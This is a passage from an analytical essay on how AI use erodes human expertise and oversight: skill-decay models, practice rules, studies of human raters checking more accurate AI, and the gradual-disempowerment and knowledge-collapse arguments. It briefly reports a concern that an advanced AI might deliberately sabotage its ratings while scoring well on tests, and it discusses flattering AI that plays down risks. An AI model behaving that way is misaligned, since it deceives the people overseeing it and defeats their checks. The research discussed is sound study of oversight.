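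In the model, people and the checker each contribute evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error. Suppose reviewers raise a false alarm on 5% of the work that is fine. With the numbers that Gan and Gan use, the share of errors they detect is then

detection = Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

K is the reviewers' trained skill, G is the information from the checker (0 when the checker fails), and 0.25 is what people could see without special training. Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

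If skill rises from 2 units to 3, people without a checker detect about 56% of errors instead of 44%, or 120 more per 1,000 errors. With the weakest checker in the illustration (G = 2.25), the same improvement raises the number caught by about 75 per 1,000. With the strongest (G = 16), it raises the number by about one, because people and checker together already find nearly everything. Practice costs the same in all three cases, so an organisation with a strong checker gains very little from paying for it until the checker fails.

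Gan and Gan then calculate how much practice and training would minimise the organisation's total expected cost, including all the harm from missed errors. The table shows what happens when each checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Detection while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
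| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with invented parameters, not from measurements of any workplace. They show that an organisation can end up with almost no fallback without anyone being careless. In the illustration, the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors overall than the one with the worst (8.8% compared with 15.0%), but it misses many more while the checker is unavailable (41.3% compared with 23.0%).

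So if all errors are equally harmful and equally common at all times, the organisation is right to cut practice. It should cut less if errors are more frequent when the checker fails, for example because the same software update broke the checker and introduced the errors. An organisation that doesn't bear the full harm will also keep too little skill. In the illustration, an organisation that uses the intermediate checker and bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of the 50% it would detect if it bore all the harm.

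The result depends on people and the checker being substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for instance by producing findings that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool could lead an organisation to keep more skill. The model also depends on people knowing when the checker has failed. If the checker keeps running but stops detecting a certain kind of error, nobody starts rebuilding their skill, and reviewers who wait for its warnings will miss those errors too.

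Colleagues who can judge a question unaided are part of this reserve, and answering questions helps keep them in practice. An office that sends its questions to AI instead stops both using and maintaining the reserve. The engineer at Anthropic who once knew every setting of a tool, but now had to ask AI, may be an example.

### A promise to retrain is not a reserve

If an organisation accepts this and plans to train people only once the checker fails, the training may come too late. Gan and Gan illustrate the problem with a simple example in which reviewers need 1 unit of skill to do the job safely, lose 10% of their skill each period, and benefit from new training only four periods after it starts.

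If the checker fails when they have exactly 1 unit, they will have 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.729. Their decisions in those three periods will fall short, however good the training is. To have 1 unit left for the last of them, they need to start with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The exponent is 3 although the delay is four periods, because people make the first decision at the moment of failure, before any skill has decayed. By the fifth decision, the new training has begun to help. With a delay of eight periods, the same calculation gives 1 / 0.9⁷, or about 2.09, so reviewers would need more than twice the skill the job requires.

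The reserve can be smaller if some people are already in training, or if working without the checker is enough to restore skill, as it may have been in Norway. The organisation could also postpone decisions or accept more false alarms. In the illustration, for the organisation with the strongest checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

Borrowing experts from elsewhere would be quicker than training new ones. But if many organisations rely on the same AI and it fails for all of them, they will be looking for the same few people, who may be out of practice too.

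### Jobs that require recent practice

Some industries require a minimum amount of practice instead of leaving it to the employer. To keep an active licence, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Gan and Gan add that operators take an operating test every year and rehearse certain emergencies, using a simulator where necessary.

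To fly a type of aircraft, US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in it within the previous 90 days. Recent practice seems to matter. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience.

But a rule that counts flights doesn't ensure that pilots practise without automation. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often they did.

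The European Union's AI Act is even vaguer. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would verify that they could work without it. A hospital could meet the requirement by appointing an expert who never again reads a scan without AI.

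These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Organisations could use the time to adopt something like the reactor rules. Gan and Gan suggest a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without AI, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum.

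### When overseeing AI wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents harms the people who do it. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. The argument contradicts an assumption behind practice requirements, that overseeing AI is at least harmless to the overseer.

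An agent may edit files, run programs and contact other systems faster than anyone can follow. The user often just approves one step after another, until they stop reading what they approve. Because the agent does the work, the user also loses track of the task and their skills weaken from lack of practice, yet they have to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared to take over when it fails.

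Mitchell and colleagues add that the harm could spread to later AI models. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if users approve steps without checking them, their approvals could reinforce mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument combines problems that need different remedies. Someone who is tired of approving requests can take a break, and someone who has lost track of a task can read up on it. Neither has lost any skill. Gan and Gan make the same distinction and model only lost competence. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older kinds of automation, people writing essays with chatbots, and developers' accounts of their own work. It supports the claim that people oversee agents badly, but shows little about how fast they lose the underlying skills. Some overseers may even learn from the AI, as the endoscopists in Japan with high detection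 rates seem to have done.

### Simulation instead of routine work

Even if routine use of AI weakens skills, organisations may not have to give the routine work back to people. Gan and Gan argue that simulations and exercises can replace that work, provided they maintain the particular skill people would need. They cite research in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, either on real patients or in simulation. They see no harm in doctors shifting their attention to other parts of the job, as long as hospitals preserve the abilities needed when AI is absent or misleading.

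This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only everyday work can maintain expertise. But the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, and they still found fewer adenomas than before. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it, and practice may also need to include feedback on what people missed. Simulations can also include only the errors their designers have thought of, whereas a colleague's odd question may concern one that nobody expected.

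An organisation may also decide that it no longer needs a skill. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says they no longer need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of the complications. Similarly, people who check an AI's answers can safely lose their skill only if another check catches the same errors, and a second AI model that shares many of the first one's mistakes may not.

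To find out whether people still have the skill, Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in otherwise sound work and asking reviewers to find them without the checker. A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases could distinguish a team that detects half of the errors from one that detects 90%. It would be too imprecise to show the skill lost in a single period without practice, so an organisation would have to repeat the test over longer intervals or combine many reviewers' results.

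## Human raters checking AI that is more accurate than they are

Practice can keep reviewers from losing their skill, but it can't make them more accurate than a very good AI. Once the AI is clearly better than the people around you, they will usually be wrong when they disagree with it, and asking them starts to seem like a waste of time.

Arithmetic supports this objection. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, suppose that each has two possible answers and that the AI improves until it gets only 20 wrong. The colleague still gets 200 wrong, and the AI's errors remain uncorrelated with the colleague's. They disagree on 212 questions, and the AI is wrong on 16 of those, or about 8%. Someone who always took the colleague's side would make 200 errors instead of 20.

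### Deferring to the more reliable authority

Before chatbots existed, philosophers were already debating how far to defer to doctors and other experts. Preemptionism is the view that when you learn what an authority believes, you should adopt that belief and let it replace your own reasons instead of adding it to them. Linda Zagzebski defended this view in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. According to Baril's review, she counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities, so including AI would not be strange.

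*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the case for deferring to AI. If a source is reliably more accurate than you, combining its answers with your own evidence risks making you less accurate.

Lange rejects the conclusion, partly because an authority can overlook something that a non-expert knows. An AI's good record may lead users to assume that it has already taken everything into account. Human experts also tend to show when they are unsure, for example by hesitating, whereas an AI may give no such sign. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict ends up with a diagnosis they don't understand. A chatbot that explains its answers partly avoids this last problem.

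Lange proposes that people normally defer to an AI with a proven record, while treating its answer as one reason among others. They should hold back from deferring when the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, when it has shown bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or when they know something relevant that it plausibly didn't consider.

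An ordinary colleague is rarely as reliable as a much better AI, so under these rules the colleague's disagreement alone changes nothing. But the colleague may still know something that matters, for example that the team is about to delete the database table someone asked the AI to speed up.

Preemptionists leave some room for doubt too. According to Jäger's (2022) critical survey, *Epistemic Authority*, the preemptionist Thomas Grundmann allows a layperson to reject an authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if it contains a logical mistake, or if it implies something false in another field. Jäger adds that a small lead isn't enough to make someone an authority, so a person who is right 78% of the time needn't defer to one who is right 80% of the time. Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemptionism but still thinks that a person can rationally disagree with an authority only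 in a limited range of cases.

Preemptionism is about what a person should believe, which leaves open what they should write down. A doctor can record a diagnosis before reading the AI's, then act on the AI's. Other people can still use the doctor's diagnosis as an independent check.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Three studies of AI oversight, all co-authored by Rishub Jain, tested whether people can improve on the answers of an AI that is more accurate than they are. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in response to users. Online raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and so did an AI that could search the web.

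The AI judged every sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. If this share was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of the human raters. This happened for 280 sentences, on which people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
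| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding the doubtful cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with raters who also saw its evidence deciding the doubtful cases | 91.3% |

Always deferring to the AI was therefore not the best policy, even though the AI was more accurate overall. A preemptionist could reasonably reply that the AI isn't an authority on sentences where its confidence is low. But someone then has to find out where its authority ends, and Jain and colleagues could do so only because they had people's independent answers.

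They also tested which parts of the AI's work to show raters for the doubtful sentences. Raters who saw only its search results and the passages it had selected did better where the AI was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did best where it was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than raters without help where it was wrong. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor misled them, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it.

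As raters gained practice, their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. With these practised raters, the combined accuracy was 90.3%. Some of the earlier rise to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice, since raters could take part more than once. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

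### When the AI is better even where it is unsure

The second study found almost no gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions that tested factual knowledge, reasoning, reading of long texts and detection of deception. They left out one set of questions that the AI, GPT-5-mini, answered almost perfectly. On the test portion of the rest, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

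People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so people could have corrected roughly 29% of its errors. In Zöller and colleagues' study, individual physicians caught a similar share, 30% to 38%, of the diagnoses that models missed. But using people's answers where the AI was unsure raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers on the 952 test questions, and the test had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

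In the fact-checking study, people did better than the AI on sentences where the AI had low confidence. In this study, GPT-5-mini was still more accurate than people on the questions where it was least confident (37.7% versus 28.4%). On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Most of the experiments used older, simpler systems, and their results varied widely.

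*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers one explanation, a model in which people treat the AI's answer as new evidence even when it rests on information they already had. An AI that is too weak may then mislead people more than it helps them, and a very strong AI is more accurate without the person. The two together outperform either alone only between these extremes, and this range narrows as their knowledge overlaps more.

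### Opportunity and realised gain

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent of the three studies, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Many of the tasks resembled AI oversight, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The study used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. For every 1,000 items, the human answers compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6's as follows.

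| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 |
| People wrong | 155 | 220 |

When only one side was right, the people were right 45% of the time. The objection is therefore correct that their disagreement was more often their own error, but only slightly more often. The people's errors were also less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's errors were with each other (0.60).

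A less accurate checker can therefore be better. People were less accurate than either model overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. People were right on about 37% of the test items Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 24% for Gemini. This is some of the best evidence that people can add something a second AI would not, though it compares three people with one model.

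Shi and colleagues call the 127 items per 1,000 on which people could correct the AI the opportunity. Whether anyone benefits depends on knowing when to trust the people. The realised gain over using the AI alone is

gain = AI errors replaced by right answers − right AI answers replaced by errors

| Whom to believe when only one side is right | Right answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always the people | 625 |
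| Whichever a coin toss picks | 639 |
| Always Sonnet | 653 |
| Always the side that is right | 780 |

The last row can't be used as a method, because it requires always knowing which side is right, and anyone who knew that would need neither side. A practical rule has to predict which side is right from something visible, such as each side's confidence.

The researchers tried such rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, it did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. However, one simple rule, which chose the people or Sonnet according to which side's answers agreed more among themselves, raised accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 67.9%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 79.1%.

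The rules did badly because confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the human raters was even less informative, at 64%. Sonnet also gave some wrong answers with complete consistency. The simple rule favoured the AI when both sides were unanimous, so it ignored 39 correct human answers on unsafe instructions for the household robot.

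Many of the missed corrections were on the tasks most relevant to AI safety. On three datasets about unsafe actions and deception, three rules all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, they all missed only 3% to 4%.

### Corrections that are partly luck

Nobody could take advantage of every case where a rater is right and the AI is wrong, because in some of them the rater is right by luck. On questions with two possible answers, a coin toss would correct half of the AI's errors. It would also overturn half of the AI's right answers, and nobody could tell from the coin which tosses to believe.

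One of Shi and colleagues' datasets asked which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. People corrected a little over a third of Sonnet's errors on this task, fewer than they would have by guessing at random. They corrected only 28% of its errors about whether a message was deceptive. Some of these corrections may reflect real insight, but the totals don't show it. People corrected just over half of Sonnet's errors on factual questions that required a written answer, where guessing is much less likely to explain the results.

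Knowing the kind of task may help more than knowing how confident each side is. On one group of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions and 15 safe ones that Sonnet would have carried out. Having the robot stop whenever people objected would therefore have been better than relying on Sonnet alone, if unsafe actions do more harm than unnecessary refusals. But Shi and colleagues noticed this pattern after collecting the answers, so the rule would need testing on new tasks. When they had another model assign questions using patterns from Xu and colleagues' study, the results were no better overall than the AI's alone.

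### AI assistance can remove the corrections

Shi and colleagues also gave some raters AI help. In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on items that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so they would have corrected about 71 of Sonnet's errors per 1,000 items instead of 127.

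In the other version, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers for raters to review. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that tracked only its raters' overall accuracy would have seen an improvement. It would also see one if a colleague started passing on the AI's answers.

In one item, a user asked a chatbot whether music can have negative effects. Two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film. All three raters without help chose that reply, which the original user had also preferred. All three raters who read Sonnet's explanation chose the other reply. Sonnet had written that the film question was out of place. The film may have come up earlier in the conversation. The original user would have known,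 but the raters and Sonnet couldn't check because the researchers hadn't shown them that part.

The advice may not explain the whole drop in corrections. The raters who had help were different people from those who worked without it, and the researchers have no record of assigning them at random. On two datasets, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when advising raters, so some of their advice was probably worse than the answers they gave alone. Still, in both of the other studies, seeing the AI's answers did not help people where the AI was wrong.

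### Online workers, difficult tasks and experts

These results could underestimate what a good colleague would catch. The raters were online workers without particular expertise, who in Shi and colleagues' study earned about $15 for an hour-long session. An experienced engineer reviewing a change to a familiar system knows far more about the task than these raters did. Researchers don't know how many of the raters without AI assistance looked things up online.

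The choice of tasks has the opposite effect. Shi and colleagues only accepted datasets on which their screening model scored below 70%, so that there would be enough errors to correct. They rejected a test for hidden backdoors in computer code because the model scored 95.8%. If people could correct the same 37% of errors there, that would be about 1.5% of items instead of 12.7%. Newer models are stronger, so people will find fewer errors on tasks like these, though each error may matter more if AI is doing more important work.

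Few tests combine experts with recent models. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) compares models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members at sorting summaries of management research ideas into four levels of quality. An answer counted as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that published the study. The experts' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, and 11 leading general models averaged 31.1%, but a small model trained on past publication records reached 59.2%.

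On the 89 ideas for which the experts had a clear majority, only the trained AI was right on 32 and only the experts were right on 13. Always choosing the right one in those cases would have raised accuracy from the AI's 62.9% to 77.5%. But while the experts were right on 13 of the 33 ideas the AI got wrong, random guesses among the four levels would have been right on about eight. The experts also hardly agreed with one another, which makes it harder to know when to believe them. A journal's standing is an imperfect measure of quality, so some of the experts' apparent mistakes may have been good judgements.

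Experts may contribute more when they have information that the AI lacks. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition in which people used their knowledge of a field to add information missing from the data. One team that attempted all 17 challenges reported that this consistently worked better than automation alone. Some participants also chose a prediction model with a slightly worse score because they suspected that the best-scoring one wouldn't work as well on new data. These are participants' own accounts, and they were directing AI agents, not checking finished answers. But the accounts fit Lange's exception for people who know something the AI didn't consider.

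### Oversight when nobody knows the right answer

The objection that AI is more accurate than its human raters depends on a measurement of the AI's accuracy. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to obtain as AI overtakes the experts who supply the answers.

Jain and colleagues also worry that an advanced AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings. It could have an excellent record on test questions and still give false answers when it mattered. People can cheat too, but institutions have much more experience guarding against that. Jain and colleagues argue that on questions about what people want, people are by definition more accurate than AI.

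These are good reasons to keep people involved in oversight, but they don't make any particular rater a good check. A rater who approves whatever the AI suggests offers no protection against sabotage, and training on those ratings could reinforce the AI's mistakes.

Shi and colleagues suggest having raters give their own answers before seeing any advice. The researchers want to test this on questions where the AI is confident but wrong, because a rule that uses the AI's confidence to decide which questions a person checks may never select those.

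## Gradual disempowerment and the loss of human cross-checks

A company that replaces its human raters with AI loses some of the people who might have objected to a bad decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if businesses, governments and the media all replace people in this way, humanity could permanently lose its influence over society. The paper argues that this could happen even if AI improves gradually and never tries to seize power.

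### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also need people, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and cooperative. A government funded by income tax benefits from good schools, and one that relies on human soldiers must consider that they might refuse to fire on a crowd.

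Some of the evidence that this need matters comes from rentier states, which live mainly on oil revenue or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. These countries also differ from others in many ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference in responsiveness comes from the missing taxes.

The next step is a forecast that companies and governments will adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and that those that refuse will fall behind. As AI does more of the work, people would earn and pay less of the money that institutions depend on, and fewer officials would be able to bend a rule that makes no sense in a particular case. Firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, which would hasten the change. People already take many of their questions to AI, as the decline of Stack Overflow suggests, but no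 government yet gets most of its taxes from AI or runs its police without officers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may not restrain a harmful economy, because the economy also influences the state. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both public opinion and the law. A remedy in one area can also move the problem to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they then rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

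In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but decide very little. In the worst one, people struggle to survive because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. There are historical examples of single steps in this process, such as the tobacco campaign, but not of the whole process. Kulveit and colleagues say we can easily overlook how much institutions' need for people protects us, because we have never seen a society without that need. This is plausible, but nobody can test the claim directly without such a society to observe.

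### Noticing, telling and contesting

Kulveit et al. point out that officials use judgement when they apply the law, that police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that the public can question human officials and hold them to account. An AI's decisions may be too complex for people to review, and the review may depend on more AI. Such a review would be a weak check if the reviewing model shared the first model's errors. The paper doesn't discuss colleagues who check each other's answers.

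The rest of the link to expertise networks is an inference. For an institution to correct a mistake, someone has to notice it, tell others and get the institution to reconsider. In the Deloitte case, Rudge noticed the false references, journalists told the public, and the firm corrected its report.

AI could weaken each of these steps. Fewer people will notice a mistake if unused skills fade. Those who do notice may have nobody to tell. If a hundred people wrongly lose a welfare payment and each asks a chatbot about it in private, none of them learns about the other 99. Somebody who proves the decision wrong still needs an official who understands it and has the power to change it.

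Small losses at each step compound. If people notice 80% of an institution's errors, report 80% of those, and succeed with 80% of their reports, the institution corrects 51% of its errors. If all three shares fall to 60%, it corrects only 22%. These numbers are invented. AI could also raise the shares. For example, a chatbot might tell someone that an institution's refusal looks unlawful and help them write an appeal they would never have written alone.

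### A model of shrinking knowledge

Asking an AI can be the best choice for one person and still leave others worse off. Economists call such an effect an externality when the person who causes it has no reason to take it into account. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer's main reward is a working system. A clear public explanation would help many other programmers but bring the engineer little. If an AI fixes the bug, the engineer may learn nothing to put in such an explanation.

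Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem with two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is shared. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms, and in the model it is useless without general knowledge. People choose how much effort to put into learning about their own case. That effort also adds a little to the general knowledge that the next group inherits, but each person's contribution is too small to benefit them, so they ignore it when deciding how much effort to make.

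When an AI advises people only on their own cases, it improves their decisions today. But the better the advice, the less they gain from learning for themselves, so they add less to general knowledge.

General knowledge also goes out of date. The model measures it by its precision, X, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error in people's estimates. If people add c units of precision in one period, and changes in the world add Σ² to the variance, the stock in the next period is given by

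1/X(next) = 1/(X + c) + Σ²

Suppose X is 4 and Σ² is 0.05. People must add 1 unit per period to keep the stock at 4, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI leads them to add only half a unit, the stock would fall to about 2.9 and stay there if their effort didn't change again. But less general knowledge also makes learning about one's own case less useful, so people make even less effort and the stock falls further.

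Whether this decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people respond when the reward for effort changes. The critical value in the model is 4, at which a 1% smaller reward reduces effort by about 4%. When little general knowledge is left and the stock halves, people need to contribute only a quarter as much as before to maintain it, but how much they actually contribute depends on the elasticity.

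| Elasticity of effort | Contribution needed after the stock halves | Contribution people make |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 of the earlier amount | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

At an elasticity of 2, people contribute more than enough and knowledge recovers. At 6, they contribute too little and knowledge keeps falling towards zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. With an elasticity above 4, a society can avoid collapse only if it starts with enough general knowledge and the AI isn't too accurate. Below 4, this collapse doesn't happen, but more accurate AI still leaves people with less general knowledge, and the amount approaches zero as the AI's accuracy increases without limit.

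Long-run welfare is therefore highest at some limited level of AI accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that a regulator could improve welfare by adding random noise to the AI's advice. If knowledge were already close to collapse, the regulator would first withhold the advice until knowledge recovered. Better sharing of what people learn always improves welfare in the basic model and makes collapse less likely.

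Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely theoretical", and it doesn't predict whether or when a real profession will reach this point. The model also leaves out colleagues catching each other's errors, and it assumes the AI's advice is imprecise but never biased. All of the harm in the model comes from lost learning, so a mistake that an AI repeats to thousands of users would be an additional harm.

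### Whether knowledge would really collapse

The result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect it to vary between occupations. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, so they may keep learning even when an AI answers well. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that receive AI at different times to see how much less they contribute to public documentation and discussion. Such a study would be useful, but it couldn't directly establish which side of the critical value of 4 a profession is on, because it would measure the response to AI rather than the response to a change in reward.

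Kallel and El Louadi also warn that falling activity on Stack Overflow may overstate the loss, because some of the same reasoning may now happen in private chats and company wikis. Even if the knowledge survives there, the public cannot check it.

A more serious objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to all biologists. AI may also make people's own learning more useful to others, for instance by helping a doctor publish a report on a difficult case. If these contributions outweigh the effort that AI displaces, better AI would increase the stock of knowledge.

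Acemoglu and colleagues consider part of this objection. In one version of their model, AI adds general knowledge of its own, so the stock never falls to zero. More accurate advice still reduces the stock, but only because they hold the AI's contribution fixed while its advice improves. If the same technical progress improves both, the stock could grow or shrink. They expect AI to contribute most where a computer can check the answer, as in formal proofs, and least where checking is slow or expensive. If they are right, collapse is most plausible in fields that rely on human judgement to find errors.

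In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticizes how people learn in the model, objecting that its generations are identical and never overlap, and that everyone wants the same things. A real workplace has older colleagues who learned without AI and may enjoy teaching. Robbins argues that including overlapping generations would change the model's main results about stability. But if younger staff never acquire the knowledge they would later have to pass on, the overlap might only delay a collapse.

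People can also start learning again when copied answers fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues based on Rogers' paradox. The paradox is that easy copying spreads through a population without making it better off on average, because too few people still learn from the world directly. In the simulation, the paradox remained when people could copy from an AI, but disappeared when they could override the AI and relearn after a copied answer failed. In real life, people have to notice the failure first, which is easier with a crashing program than with a subtly wrong diagnosis.

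Past alarms are also a reason for caution. Kallel and El Louadi recall that in Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing will make people forgetful. They accept that AI differs from writing in one important way, because it can replace reasoning as well as the storage of its results. Their most useful test is whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing, as it should if the model is right. They know of no study that has observed this whole process.

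The effect may also depend on how many AI systems people use. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a single global AI with local ones trained on nearby or topic-specific data. In the model, the local systems improve learning in every setting, while replacing them with the global one worsens learning on at least one subject. This is another theoretical result, but it gives an office a reason not to send every question to the same assistant.

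### Would people see it coming?

One objection in Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, is that people who lose influence slowly have time to notice and respond. Davidson argues that if AI is truthful and does what its owners want, it can warn them about where things are heading and help them coordinate. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so only a few leaders would have to agree.

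Davidson also doubts that people would lose their economic power. They would no longer earn wages, but some would still own the companies, and governments could tax whatever AI earned. People would also keep their influence over culture because they would be the main customers. Davidson therefore expects a small group of people to end up with most of the power, unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its owners don't share. Davidson thinks everyone could lose power even if AI is aligned, but considers this about ten times less likely than either of the other two disasters.

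Kulveit and colleagues' paper contains partial answers. Owning property protects people only while the state enforces their rights, and the state is one of the institutions that may stop needing people. Capital may also lose its influence when technology changes quickly, as happened to English landowners during the industrial revolution. Customers choose what they consume, but culture shapes what they want. And even if every AI followed its instructions faithfully, the institutions giving them could drift away from what people need.

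These answers make it more plausible that ordinary people would lose power than that presidents and chief executives would. Kulveit and colleagues don't explain in much detail how the people in charge would lose control of AI that obeyed them. This disagreement matters less for cross-checks, because if a few people control the institutions and everyone else's work is unnecessary, most people still have little power to contest a mistake.

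Davidson also sets out the strongest version of the thesis, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, hundreds of companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful AI is available, but the check fails because people don't want to hear its warnings, and most dismiss them as attacks from a rival group.

Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI may be good for people. If AI is more competent and less selfish than human officials, insisting on human decisions could do a lot of harm. This is a fair point about the quality of decisions, but people would have to know that the AI deserved their trust, and they would still need a way to find out if it stopped deserving it.

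Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways disempowerment could reinforce itself, but Jedlička thinks they neglect the ways people could slow it down. Societies argue about new technologies, form movements against them and sometimes come into open conflict. Even the expectation of powerful AI can change what people do before it arrives. Jedlička therefore considers a slow, unopposed decline unlikely.

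Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that competition will displace those who resist, and that AI could let a state predict and suppress protests. Neither side can say how strong these forces will be. Jedlička's historical examples show that people can redirect a technology, but in all of them governments and armies still needed human workers and soldiers.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

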